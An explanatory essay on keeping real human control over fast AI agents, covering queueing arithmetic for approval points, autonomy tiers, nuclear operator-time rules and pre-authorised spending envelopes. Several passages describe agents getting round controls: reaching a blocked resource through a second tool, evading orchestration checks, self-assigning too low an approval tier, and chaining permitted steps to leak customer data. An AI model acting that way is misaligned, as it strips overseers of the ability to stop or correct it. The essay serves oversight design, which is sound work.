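# Redesigning decision-making so that people keep real control of fast AI systems

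## Authority, control and the time a person has to decide

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means the arrangements people use to direct, check, correct or stop AI systems. Laws, technical standards and company rules all rely on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, and that the person in charge be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. A familiar way to meet such a requirement is an approval point, where the system proposes an action, a named person looks at it, and the action goes ahead only if that person agrees.

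Approval points work well enough when proposals arrive at the pace of ordinary office work, but AI agents produce them faster. An agent is a program built around a language model that works on a task over many steps by running commands, editing files, sending messages and calling other software. One agent can propose a new action every few minutes, and an organisation can run dozens of agents at once. An employee may then have the formal right to refuse any of these actions but no real say in what happens, because the requests arrive faster than anyone can read them.

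Authority is the recognised right to decide, approve, veto or stop an action. Effective control is the practical ability to change what the system does before harm occurs. A manager can grant authority with one line in a policy document, but not effective control, which depends on what the person can see, knows how to judge, has time to do and can bring about.

The gap between authority and control matters most where failures spread quickly. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 226 sources on advanced AI in power, water, health care, finance and other critical infrastructure, and concluded that nominal authority may not guarantee effective control during an incident. They describe a grid operator whose AI assistant recommends a switching action based on a document that an attacker has corrupted. The operator has the authority to refuse, but is tired of alerts,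 short of time and missing information, and accepts the recommendation because it looks consistent with procedure. The scenario is hypothetical, though it requires nothing unusual, and the review measures what researchers have written about, not how often such failures happen.

### What control requires

In research on automated cars, Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012) distinguish between ability, authority, control and responsibility in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*. To control a situation is to influence it so that it develops the way the controller prefers. This normally takes a loop of perceiving the situation, choosing an action, carrying it out and perceiving the result. Ability is having the means or skill to do these things, including resources such as time, tools and staff. Authority is what the rules permit an actor to do. Responsibility is a duty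 assigned to an actor beforehand, for which others hold the actor to account afterwards.

Flemisch and colleagues argue that ability should be at least as great as authority, and authority at least as great as responsibility. It is unwise to give someone the right to steer something they cannot steer, and unfair to blame someone for an outcome they had neither the right nor the means to change. In their account, the extreme breach of this order is an automated system that does all the controlling while a human keeps all the responsibility. Control does not follow automatically from the other three, because a person with both the ability and the right to act still has to act.

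In the same work, Flemisch and colleagues acknowledge an exception to their own ordering. In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars and trucks, the vehicle could take over in an emergency that left the driver too little time to react, yet the driver kept the authority to override it at that moment. They explain that the designers accepted this because liability law and regulation required that a driver can always override. Such an override has few drawbacks, and it may help if, for example, the automation brakes for a plastic bag and the driver has a few seconds to react. It becomes a problem when people count it as a safeguard for emergencies in which no driver could use it.

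Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, apply the ordering to AI in general. They say a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. They treat this as one condition of meaningful human control, a moral and legal standard that began in the debate on autonomous weapons.

For someone who has to approve an agent's actions, ability means having information, competence, time and a working way to intervene. Suppose an agent that maintains a shop's software asks permission to run a command that will restructure the customer database.

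The reviewer first needs to know which database the command will affect, what it will change there and why the agent proposed it. A request that shows only the command leaves out most of this.

Competence is the knowledge to judge what one sees, and even experts can have too little of it. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that developers often do not understand the effects of code changes in the complex systems they work on. Manheim and Homewood infer that a person who watches such changes in real time provides no meaningful oversight, although automated tests may still catch errors.

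Time is the requirement that fast systems attack most directly, and the only one of the four that yields readily to arithmetic.

To give a person real control, a refusal must block every route the agent could take to the same result. If the agent can reach the same database through a second tool, refusing it the first does not keep it out. In *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, Besanson (2026) ranks the places where a rule can be enforced by how well they prevent such workarounds. An instruction in the agent's prompt is weak. A check in the code that coordinates the agent is stronger, though the agent may find a way around it. A tool that itself refuses the action is stronger still, and a barrier wholly outside the agent's process, such as a network permission, is strongest.

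These needs can partly substitute for one another. A clear display shortens the time a reviewer needs, and so does experience. But each need must still be met to some degree. A well-informed expert lacks control over that database if they have only three seconds to decide, as does a well-rested novice who has an afternoon but too little experience to judge.

### Oversight, control and the loop

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, and object that regulators often use the two words interchangeably. In their usage, control takes place before or during operation, at the level of engineering and daily management, and aims to prevent failures. Examples are a spending limit in the software and a requirement that a person approve a payment before it is sent. Oversight either takes place afterwards or belongs to policy and governance. It includes audits, accident reports, appeals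 and legal liability, which detect failures, repair them, or give someone a reason to avoid the next one. A mixed case is a person who watches a system live and steps in when something looks wrong. Manheim and Homewood count this as active oversight, and add that it can prevent failures only if the person has some means of control.

Review after the fact is a weaker safeguard when an action can't be undone. A bank that discovers a fraudulent transfer in time can reverse it, so late detection works almost as well as prevention, but nobody can reverse the publication of a password. Where no better measure exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough one that multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. Auditors can recognise most of the bad actions they examine and still undo little of the harm. If they examine a tenth of all actions, recognise eight in ten of the bad ones they examine,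 and can repair half of the damage they find, they undo 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 4%, of the harm.

The distinction between overseeing a system and being part of it is not always clear. Manheim and Homewood concede that a factory inspector who rejects faulty goods at the end of an automated line could be described either way, and that managers choose the description when they document the system. That choice does not affect whether the inspector catches a faulty part before it reaches a customer.

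The vocabulary of the loop sorts the same arrangements by where the person stands.

- A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot carry out an action until a person has decided on it.
- A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in.
- A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts and no person is in a position to change the outcome in time. People may still have set the limits beforehand, and they may study the record later, which Manheim and Homewood list as "human-after-the-loop".

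These labels describe a system's design but are poor evidence that people control it. Manheim and Homewood judge that a person in the loop who merely confirms a computed result adds only a veneer of human oversight to an essentially automated process. On-the-loop systems such as automatic flight guidance, hospital infusion pumps and industrial robots combine fixed limits with continuous human monitoring, but human error, miscommunication and alert fatigue still cause failures in them.

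People can also sometimes keep control of a system without being in the loop. The system that meters fuel into a car engine works far too fast for anyone to supervise, but engineers control it by setting its limits in advance, because they know the whole system and every condition it will meet. They don't have such complete knowledge of an agent with access to a company's email, code and payment software, which is why organisations want a person overseeing it. According to Manheim and Homewood, that oversight fails when harm happens before the person can understand the situation and react.

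### The arithmetic of review

An action's decision window is the time between its proposal and the last moment when a decision can still affect it. For a payment that sits in a bank's outgoing batch until five o'clock, the window may be several hours. For a command that an agent runs as soon as it writes it, the window is close to zero unless something holds the command back.

Two things use up the window. The request waits until a reviewer is free, and then the reviewer needs some time to understand and judge it, the review time. So a person has effective control over the action only if

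waiting time + review time ≤ decision window.

Thapa and colleagues list the steps between the start of unsafe behaviour and its containment: a person or system detects the behaviour, a person checks that the alert is real, an operator interprets it and escalates it to someone with the authority to decide, that person approves a response, someone carries it out, and someone confirms that it worked. They recommend judging a safeguard by the total time from the start of the behaviour to its containment. A detector that fires within a second helps little if approval takes an hour.

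How long a request waits depends above all on utilisation, the share of the reviewers' available time that incoming requests take up:

utilisation = requests per hour ÷ (number of reviewers × reviews per hour each).

When requests arrive at least as fast as reviewers can clear them (a ratio of 1 or above), the queue grows for as long as the load lasts. Queues can also form below 1 because requests arrive unevenly. Reviewers may get no requests in one minute and five in the next, and they cannot save the idle time for later. The busier they already are, the longer they take to clear the backlog.

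Besanson applies a standard result from queueing theory to requests of this kind. The mean wait is

W = P ÷ (c × μ − λ).

λ (lambda) is the number of requests that arrive per hour, c is the number of reviewers, and μ (mu) is the number of reviews that one busy reviewer completes per hour. The team can complete at most c × μ reviews per hour, so its spare capacity is c × μ − λ. P is the probability that every reviewer is busy when a new request arrives. W is the wait before the review starts and excludes the review itself.

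P comes from the Erlang C formula, which engineers first used for telephone exchanges. The formula is P = B ÷ (A + B), where B is aᶜ ÷ (c! × (1 − utilisation)) and A is the sum of aᵏ ÷ k! for every k from 0 to c − 1. In both, a is λ ÷ μ, the average number of reviewers at work.

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another, around a steady average rate (a Poisson process). It also assumes that many reviews are short and a few are long (an exponential distribution), and that all requests wait in one queue, with the next request going to whichever reviewer is free. Agents can easily break the assumption of independence. If fifty of them depend on one service and that service fails, they may all ask for help in the same minute. Such bunching makes waits longer, so the formula probably underestimates them.

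Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each take 20 actions an hour, for a total of 1,000 actions an hour. Suppose also that a competent person needs an average of two minutes to judge each action. These numbers are hypothetical and rounded to keep the arithmetic simple.

Reviewing everything would take 2,000 minutes of work every hour, so the company would need 34 people working almost without a pause to keep the queue from growing. That is two reviewers for every three agents, which would remove much of the reason for having agents.

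So the company sends only one action in ten to people for review. The team of four then gets 100 requests an hour and can review 120, at 30 each, so utilisation is 100 ÷ 120, or 83%. With a = 3.33, A is 16.1 and B is 30.9, so P is 0.66. Dividing P by the spare capacity of 20 reviews an hour gives a mean wait of 0.033 hours, or about two minutes, so the team appears to be well run.

The company then adds nine agents and changes nothing else. One action in ten still goes to a person, so the reviewers now receive 118 requests an hour. Their utilisation rises to 98%, and their spare capacity falls from 20 reviews an hour to 2. Requests have increased by 18%, but the mean wait is nearly fifteen times as long, at about 29 minutes. If the company had kept its 50 agents and hired a fifth reviewer instead, the wait would have dropped to about 24 seconds.

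| Requests per hour | Reviewers | Utilisation | Mean wait | Mean wait plus review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 83% | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 118 | 4 | 98% | 29 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 100 | 5 | 67% | 24 seconds | 2 minutes 24 seconds |

A time limit longer than the average decision time can still be too short for many requests. With four reviewers and 100 requests an hour, the mean time from request to decision is just under four minutes, but on the same assumptions about 29% of requests would miss a five-minute limit.

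An action may have a window of only one minute, as when an agent is about to send customers a message and the mail system releases it after sixty seconds. With four reviewers, the average request is still in the queue when the minute ends. With five, the mean wait of 24 seconds fits inside the window, but the review itself takes two minutes, so the staff are mostly not in control. A manager whose dashboard reports only waiting times would wrongly conclude that they are. Besanson's test has the same weakness, because it compares the mean wait alone with the reversibility window, his term for the time within which someone can undo an action without mounting cost. The test should add the review time to the wait before making that comparison.

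Hiring more reviewers would not solve the problem in this case. The model lets review times vary around two minutes, so even with unlimited reviewers and no queue, only about 39% of reviews would finish within the minute. Those are presumably the easy cases, where a person adds least.

Besanson insists that the system must refuse the action when the minute runs out. If it let unjudged actions through instead, the approval point would stop working whenever the reviewers were busy. Refusal keeps the harm out and works well as a fallback, but as the normal way of working it would also block most of the harmless messages, and the staff would soon be under pressure to keep things moving. A reviewer who needs two minutes and has one can keep up only by judging less carefully, which can end in rubber-stamping, the approval of requests without judging them.

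Besanson concludes from the formula that whoever writes the rule for sending actions to a human also sets the workload of the people who receive them. An organisation therefore cannot sensibly have one department set that rule and another set the number of reviewers.

### Faster drafts and longer queues

So far the agents have overloaded the reviewers with too many tasks. A queue can also grow when the number of tasks stays the same and the average task takes less human time. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows how this can happen in a mathematical model of a team that shares one pool of attention.

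In one worked example, a person who does a task by hand needs one hour on average, and the time varies little from task to task. With AI, the draft takes no human time and a reviewer spends half an hour checking it. In 15% of cases the reviewer misses an error, and repairing it later takes about 2.3 hours on average. The mean human time per task is therefore 0.5 + 0.15 × 2.3, or about 0.85 hours. A report to management would show a saving of 15%.

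The wait tells another story. For a single queue of this type the mean wait is the product of three factors:

[utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)] × [(1 + v) ÷ 2] × mean task time.

Here v is the variance of the task times divided by the square of their mean, so it measures how unpredictable those times are. (The exponential review times in Besanson's formula correspond to v = 1.) AI lowers the first and last factors, but it raises v from 0.10 to 1.25 because most tasks are now short and a few are very long. This doubles the middle factor. With one new task every two hours, the mean wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. The wait is longer with AI because an occasional long repair occupies the team and delays every task behind it.

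The effect reverses above about 0.76 tasks an hour. The manual team is then so near its limit that the time AI saves matters more than the unpredictability it adds, and the AI route has the shorter queue. At one task an hour or more, the manual team cannot keep up, while the AI route can until arrivals reach about 1.18 an hour. So in this model, AI drafting can shorten or lengthen the queue, depending on whether it saves enough time to make up for the repairs, which an average will not show.

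The numbers are illustrative, and the quoted waits exclude the work on the task itself. With that work included, both routes take about 93 minutes from start to finish at one task every two hours, because the longer queue on the AI route roughly cancels the time saved by faster drafting. The AI route becomes slower overall if slightly more errors escape. At 20% instead of 15%, with the same kind of repairs, the mean human time per task is still just under an hour, so the AI route still looks faster on the usual measure. But the wait rises to about an hour, and the whole task takes close to two hours, compared with 93 minutes by hand.

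Bartolucci and Vivo also hold the arrival rate fixed when they compare the two routes, which favours the AI. People who can produce drafts quickly tend to start more of them, and an agent that works twice as fast can send twice as many requests to the same reviewers. Utilisation then rises as well, into the steep part of the curve in the 1,000-action case.

Their other result concerns what reviewers do when the queue is long. A minute spent on one draft delays everything behind it, so the busier the team, the more a careful check costs. A reviewer who weighs that cost sensibly will check a draft only if the perceived risk of an error exceeds

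θ ÷ (κ × K),

where θ (theta) is the cost of a unit of reviewer time under the current load, κ (kappa) is how quickly checking removes errors, and K is the loss from an error that escapes. More congestion means a higher θ and so a higher bar. In one of their examples risky drafts become more common, which adds work, and the bar moves from a perceived risk of about 11% to about 33%. Drafts with nearly a one-in-three chance of containing an error then pass without a check, at a time when there are more bad drafts about.

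The model assumes that reviewers are neither lazy nor biased, that they can judge a draft's risk at a glance, and that they weigh delay against damage rationally. Real reviewers will be worse at both judging risk and making that tradeoff. The model still gives a reason not to measure control by waiting times alone. An overloaded team can either let the queue grow or keep waiting times low by judging less carefully, so a short queue is weak evidence of control unless someone also measures what the reviewers catch.

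### The terms that a designer can change

Adding reviewers shortens the wait for a review but not the review itself, so staffing alone soon stops helping. The remaining remedies act on other parts of the inequality.

An organisation can send fewer decisions to people. In the example, cutting requests from 100 an hour to 60 would reduce the mean wait for one of the four reviewers from two minutes to about ten seconds. But more actions would then go ahead without a person seeing them first, so it matters a great deal which ones those are.

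A redesign can also move decisions earlier. Someone who decides on Monday what an agent may do on Tuesday has hours to consider a question they would otherwise have a minute to answer, but they know less about the circumstances.

Quicker reviews reduce the total time in two ways, by shortening both the review itself and the wait in the queue. If better information let the four reviewers judge a request in one minute rather than two, the mean wait would fall to about three seconds, and the total time would fall from four minutes to a little over one. This is a gain only if the reviewers still catch as much as before.

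Designers can also delay the action itself. If a message is sent after ten minutes instead of one, the same five reviewers, still taking two minutes per review, can nearly always finish in time. A ten-minute delay is harmless for some actions, but for others, such as blocking an intruder on a network, the delay itself would do the damage.

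## Sorting decisions into tiers of authority

If a company's staff can review only one in ten agent actions, someone has to choose which ones. The usual way is to sort actions into tiers, each with one rule about who or what may authorise the actions in it. People then decide once for each kind of action, with time to think, and software applies their decision to every request.

Suppose a shop uses AI agents to answer customers, issue refunds and maintain its website. Its managers first list what the agents can do, then rate each action by factors such as how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. The list has to describe effects as well as tools, because "run a database command" covers both counting yesterday's orders and deleting them, which need different ratings. Each rating sets the most autonomy an agent may have for that action, though a team can always allow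 less.

Next they name the person or role that may authorise the action. Finally they record who may change the rating, since anyone who can move refunds to a lower tier can remove the approval step for every refund. Actions missing from the list also need a rule, and the cautious one is to send them to a person until someone has rated them.

### Five levels and five criteria

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this method to software security, where AI models now write programs, defend them and attack them in tests. It defines five levels of autonomy.

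| Level | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Supplies information at most | Perform the action |
| L1, advisory | Proposes an action | Decide and act, with the proposal as one input among others |
| L2, approved autonomy | Prepares the action and carries it out once approved | Approve or refuse each action |
| L3, bounded autonomy | Acts without asking, inside an envelope | Set the envelope, monitor, veto or halt, and audit a sample afterwards |
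| L4, full autonomy | Acts | Learn of the action afterwards, or not at all |

An envelope is a set of limits that an accountable person sets in advance. The system may act within those limits without asking. Ghanem thinks most disputes about human oversight are really about whether people mean L2 or L3. He also distinguishes three human roles. Operators perform or approve single actions, supervisors watch the system at L3, and an accountable owner sets the policy and answers for the results at every level, including L4.

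Five properties of an action decide how high it may go.

- *Consequence* is the severity of the harm if the action is wrong.
- *Reversibility* is whether someone can undo the action, and how quickly. Ghanem ranks it first, because a mistake that people can undo is only a cost.
- *Time-criticality* compares the decision window with the review time, and is high when the window is the shorter of the two.
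- *Verifiability* is whether some check independent of the acting model can tell a good result from a bad one. Fixed tests and mathematical proofs score highest, and a second AI model counts only if measurements show that it does not share the first one's blind spots.
- *Adversarial exposure* is whether an attacker can influence the information behind the action. It is also high when the action touches the defences themselves, such as the threshold for an alarm.

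Ghanem's assignment rule combines them.

| Highest level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| L4 | Reversibility and verifiability are high; consequence and adversarial exposure are low |
| L3 | Time-criticality is high and either reversibility or verifiability is high; or all the L4 conditions hold except one |
| L2 | Consequence is high or reversibility is low, and there is time for an informed review |
| L1 | Verifiability is low, and either consequence or adversarial exposure is high |
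| Always human | Changing the specification or an envelope, accepting remaining risk, retraining or replacing a model, disabling a control, signing off an incident |

Suppose a security agent detects thousands of login attempts from one network address and could block that address for an hour. The block is easy to reverse because it ends by itself, and the attack could succeed before a person reads the request, so the action belongs at L3. It can't go to L4, because a mistaken block shuts out real customers and an attacker can manipulate the traffic the agent monitors. Ghanem would let the agent act within limits on the length and number of blocks, and have people audit a sample afterwards.

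A mistake in new code for the shop's login system could let strangers into customers' accounts, and removing the code later would not undo what they did there. But merging the code can usually wait an hour for a person to review it properly, and Ghanem puts the merge at L2.

Suppose an agent proposes to change the specification so that an account locks after fifty wrong passwords instead of five. The new code might pass every test, because the tests check the code against the specification, which now allows fifty. An agent may draft this change, but only the people responsible for the shop's requirements can decide whether fifty is acceptable.

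The same activity can fall into different tiers in different settings. Ghanem lets an agent attack an isolated copy of a system at L3 but requires approval for each attack on a live one. Disconnecting a live server is L3 if the company has built and tested a way to restore it automatically, and L2 otherwise. So a company can sometimes safely require fewer approvals by making an action easier to undo.

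The rule leaves some cases unclear. If no independent check can show that the login code is safe, merging it meets the conditions for both L1 and L2, and the table gives no rule for choosing between them. Read literally, the L3 row also allows an irreversible action if it is urgent and easy to verify, although Ghanem describes L3 as covering reversible actions with bounded consequences. The stricter reading is safer in both cases. In his scheme, the machine cannot take an urgent action that qualifies for no envelope. He leaves each organisation to set the thresholds for "high" and "low". He presents the framework as a conceptual proposal, with no experiment to show that it reduces harm.

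### Letting the agent choose the tier

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler scheme for cybersecurity teams in financial firms. In tier 1, agents look things up, sort alerts and write summaries on their own. In tier 2, an analyst must countersign the agents' work, which includes reversible steps to contain an attack and drafts of notices to regulators. Tier 3 covers actions that are severe, hard to reverse or legally binding, or that affect customers. A named person must approve these and record why.

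In one worked example, an email that appears to come from a client asks for a transfer of €184,000. An agent judges it a likely impersonation, with medium severity and a confidence of 0.71, and recommends holding the payment. This is a tier 2 case, so the work stops until an analyst signs.

The main difference from Ghanem is that the coordinating agent assigns the tier itself, case by case, based on the type of action, its severity, its reversibility and the system's confidence. So the system that may need approval helps decide whether it needs approval. An agent that misreads a serious attack as a minor one will also choose too low a tier, and no analyst will get the chance to correct it.

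Fatouros and colleagues plan to test the routing on prepared scenarios but have not yet done so. The pass mark is 0.9 on macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that averages performance over the tiers and counts both missed and mistaken assignments. That mark may be too lenient. With 100 scenarios for each tier, an agent that treated 25 tier 3 actions as tier 1 and routed everything else correctly would score about 0.92 and pass, although a quarter of the most serious actions would go ahead with no human approval. A better test would also limit how often the agent assigns an action to too low a tier. A firm could also fix a minimum tier for each action in advance and let the agent only raise it.

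### When a review is worth its cost

Tiers based on "high" and "low" ratings leave open how much a human review would achieve. A rough test is to send an action to a person when

p × L × d > cost of the review + cost of the delay.

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error. If p is 1% and L is $10,000, the expected loss without review is $100. A reviewer who catches half of all errors (d = 0.5) saves $50 on average, and one who catches one in twenty (d = 0.05) saves $5. If the reviewer's time costs $3 and the delay costs $4, the review has an average net gain of $43 in the first case and a net loss of $2 in the second.

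Ghanem's criteria all affect these terms. An action that people can undo has a smaller L. A good automated check removes errors before a person sees the request, which lowers p. If the decision window closes before the reviewer finishes, d is zero. Attackers make p hard to estimate from past records because they look for actions that have always been safe and therefore get no review.

The test leaves out the harm done when a reviewer refuses a good action. It also uses averages, which are a poor guide when a single loss could ruin the company or kill someone. Actions that carry such a risk need a fixed rule, regardless of the test's result.

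The biggest difficulty is that d, the share of errors reviewers catch, depends on how many requests they get. For example, an AI system might take 1,000 actions an hour, each with a possible loss of $10,000. A hundred are risky, with a 1% chance of error each, and the other 900 are routine, with a 0.1% chance each. If reviewers see only the risky hundred and catch half the errors, they prevent an expected loss of $5,000 an hour. If they see all 1,000 and d drops to 0.05, they prevent $950. Reviewing everything would prevent more loss only if they still caught more than about 26% of the errors.

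Each extra request therefore makes reviewers slightly less likely to catch errors in the others. Suppose that adding one routine action to the queue lowers d from 0.5 to 0.499. Reviewing that action saves about $5. But errors in the risky hundred carry a total expected loss of $10,000, and the drop in d lets through another 0.1% of that, or $10. The extra review does more harm than good even if the reviewer's time is free.

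How steeply d falls in practice is an open question. Ghanem hypothesizes, but has not tested, that at high volume, auditing a sample of actions in an L3 envelope will catch more errors than approving every action at L2. He bases this on work by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that experts and novices alike check less carefully when automation is usually right. Their finding is more about the effect of reliable automation than the effect of long queues. Even if Ghanem is right, an audit can replace approval only for actions that people can still undo.

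### The nuclear rule on operator time

Designers of nuclear plants have long had to decide which safety actions to leave to people and which to automate. They base the decision on a minimum time for the operator to act. ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), an American standard also known as ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets out how much time an operator must have for engineers to count on, or "credit", the operator's action in a safety analysis.

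*A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the time that the standard allows operators to respond to a fault. For faults that a reactor has at least once in ten years on average, the standard allows five minutes for diagnosis, one minute to act, and another minute for each separate manipulation, such as turning a switch. For rarer faults, it allows ten minutes for diagnosis and three to act, and for the rarest, twenty and five, again with a minute per manipulation. Designers can therefore count on an action with one manipulation only after 7, 14 or 26 minutes. If the plant would become unsafe sooner, they need automatic protection.

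Under *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, a plant should need no human intervention for about 30 minutes after operators learn that a safety system is needed. The regulator acknowledges that this flat figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators take. It reasons that people are most likely to err just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms at once. Exceptions are possible where the choice is simple. For example, a safety case may count on a crane driver who is already handling a load to stop it sooner.

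ONR also lets operators start a safety system early or restore a failed one during the 30 minutes, but they should not be able to switch off one that is working correctly while the danger signal persists. The same principle would suit an AI agent's tiers. Anyone on duty could move an action to a stricter tier at once, but only the accountable owner could move it back.

The American figures are less well supported than they appear. Lee and colleagues trace them to measurements in plant simulators, but the ACRS, a committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had opposed relying on the 1994 standard because the standard's technical basis was not available for review, according to the committee's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate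 and validate the time that particular actions need.

American regulators also did not conclude that every urgent action should be automated. In an early estimate, the NRC's *Item B-17* assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and trained operators about once in 100 under high stress or once in 1,000 later on. The staff called the uncertainties very large. They eventually closed the issue with no new requirement because they judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

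These times do not apply to AI agents, whose reviewers face a constant stream of unfamiliar requests rather than a limited set of rehearsed faults. But a company can use the same method by measuring how long trained reviewers need, adding a margin, and no longer counting approval as a safeguard wherever the decision window is shorter than that total. For example, approval of the customer messages with a one-minute window would no longer count.

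### Standard, normal and emergency changes

IT departments change live systems all day, so their experience is closer to that of a company running agents. They also sort changes into tiers. A standard change is routine, low-risk and authorised in advance. A normal change goes through full assessment and approval. An emergency change takes a faster route because waiting would do more harm. Many firms also label high-risk changes "major" and send them to a change advisory board for assessment and authorisation.

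*Implementing technology change*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), shows how such categories performed in British finance. The regulator analysed over a million changes that 23 firms made in 2019. About 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes, so the category did identify riskier work. But most incidents began with changes that firms had placed in other categories. The 2,600 incidents after major changes were between an eighth and a fifth of the total, depending on which of the FCA's two totals one uses.

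The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none all year. The FCA took this as a reason to doubt that the boards provide much assurance. The high approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because fewer than 4% of the major changes that went ahead caused an incident, and even an excellent board would approve most changes. Judging the boards would require knowing whether they stopped the changes that would have failed.

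The best-known case against such boards comes from *State of DevOps 2019* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019), a survey report by DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software. The report draws on six years of data from more than 31,000 professionals. Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest performance group. The report found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that more approvals slow releases down, making each release larger and riskier.

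A survey of this kind can show that boards and poor performance go together, but not that boards cause it. Organisations with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards. DORA's performance measure also includes speed, so any approval that takes time lowers a team's score even if it does some good. The lack of a link with failure rates is more informative, because boards are meant to lower those rates.

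Later evidence is mixed. The FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems, which fits DORA's account. Firms that used DevOps for more of their development, with developers and operations staff in one team, had slightly more failed changes, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. Firms with longer-established governance arrangements did better. *The New Change Management*, by the consultancy Forrester, reports that sending every change to a board was not correlated with availability or failure rates, while effective change management was strongly correlated with availability.

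The case is strongest against sending every change to people far from the work. DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 findings. It lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, and recommends review by a colleague on the same team, automated tests, and extra scrutiny for changes that analysis flags as high-risk.

### Where tiers go wrong

A wrong rating affects every action of that kind, while a reviewer's mistake on one request affects only that request. Competent people can also disagree about ratings. Lee and colleagues found that Korean plants class a break in one pipe as a fairly frequent fault, while the American design they are based on classes it as infrequent. Under the 1994 standard, that choice alone would change the operator's minimum time from 7 minutes to 14.

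The usual remedy is to audit a sample of actions from the lower tiers and revise the ratings after incidents, which helps, but slowly. Suppose 900 actions an hour go ahead without review, 1% of them are wrong, and auditors check one action in a hundred and recognise half the errors they see. They will find an error about once every 22 hours, and about 200 wrong actions will go through in that time. Because hundreds of mistakes can happen before sampling corrects a rating, the low tiers should contain only actions whose errors the company can tolerate or undo.

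Steps that are harmless on their own can also be harmful in sequence. An agent may have permission to read customer records, compress files and upload them to a sharing service. Doing all three could publish the customer list. Rating each action separately will never catch this, so the company also needs limits on totals and combinations, which belong in the envelope.

Organizations also face steady pressure to weaken the tiers, because every approval delays someone and the benefit of a good refusal is hard to see. Some firms in the FCA's sample classed almost 20% of their changes as emergencies, compared with 3–5% overall. Old systems may explain part of the difference, but any faster route will attract people in a hurry. To counter this, Ghanem proposes that only people may widen an envelope and that the record must name who did it.

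Recording a person's name may not be enough when their own department gains from the change. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes plants that changed their safety assumptions without adequate justification. At Prairie Island in Minnesota, tests showed that an emergency water intake could not supply enough water after an earthquake. The plant's owner proposed that operators shut off less important equipment. To allow time for this, it assumed that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would survive for an hour. The NRC took enforcement action because the change needed its prior approval. Companies that run AI agents rarely have such a regulator, so they need someone outside the team that benefits to approve any move to a lower tier.

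Moving easy requests to a lower tier also raises the average time that the remaining ones take. Suppose four reviewers share 100 requests an hour, half of which take one minute each and half three. If the company moves the easy half to a lower tier, the number of requests falls by 50% but the work falls by only 25%, from 200 minutes to 150. A manager who still assumed the old average of two minutes per request would expect the team to be busy 42% of the time, when the real figure is 62.5%.

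A larger share of the requests in a queue of hard cases are wrong, which gives reviewers more reason to stay alert. But reviewers lose the easy cases that teach people what normal looks like, so the company has to schedule practice they once got on the job. It should plan staffing by minutes of work and measure review times again whenever it moves a class of actions to another tier.

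## Authorising actions in advance within fixed limits

An agent inside an envelope acts without asking, so the person responsible has to rule out bad actions before the agent proposes them.

Suppose Ana Ruiz, head of purchasing at the shop, approves every order her AI agent proposes. She sees each order but has perhaps two minutes to decide whether it is right. If she writes an envelope instead, she sets limits in advance on which orders the agent can place. She can spend a week studying last year's invoices and consulting the accountant, because the agent can't buy anything until she signs the envelope. But she has to predict what situations the agent will face, and some of her predictions will be wrong.

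Much of the appeal of authorising actions in advance is that it can reduce the cost of human oversight. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate for one bank's AI customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70–75% of the agent's variable running costs, while use of the AI model made up 20–25%. Pan concedes that the figures will differ elsewhere.

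### The parts of an envelope

A complete envelope for Ruiz's agent might look like this. The shop and its numbers are hypothetical.

| Part | Rule for the purchasing agent | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions and targets | Order packaging and cleaning supplies from twelve listed suppliers, for delivery to the shop's warehouse, with payment to the bank account on file | Unrelated purchases and payments to impostors |
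| Limit per action | €2,000 per order, including tax and delivery | One large mistake |
| Cumulative limits | €10,000 in any 24 hours and €60,000 over the life of the envelope, for all agents together | Many small mistakes |
| Rate limit | Two orders in any hour | A fault that spends the day's allowance in seconds |
| Expiry | 30 days after signature | Permission that outlives its purpose |
| Suspension | All ordering stops if a supplier's bank details change, a price is more than 20% above the last one paid, or the stock system is down for an hour | Action on assumptions that no longer hold |
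| Revocation | Ruiz or any duty manager can cancel the envelope in the payment system, with effect from the next order | A known fault that nobody can stop |
| Response at the boundary | Refuse the order, tell the agent which limit it broke, and refer it to Ruiz; no answer within four hours counts as refusal | Silent overruns |
| Owner | Ana Ruiz; only she may widen the envelope | Limits that nobody answers for |

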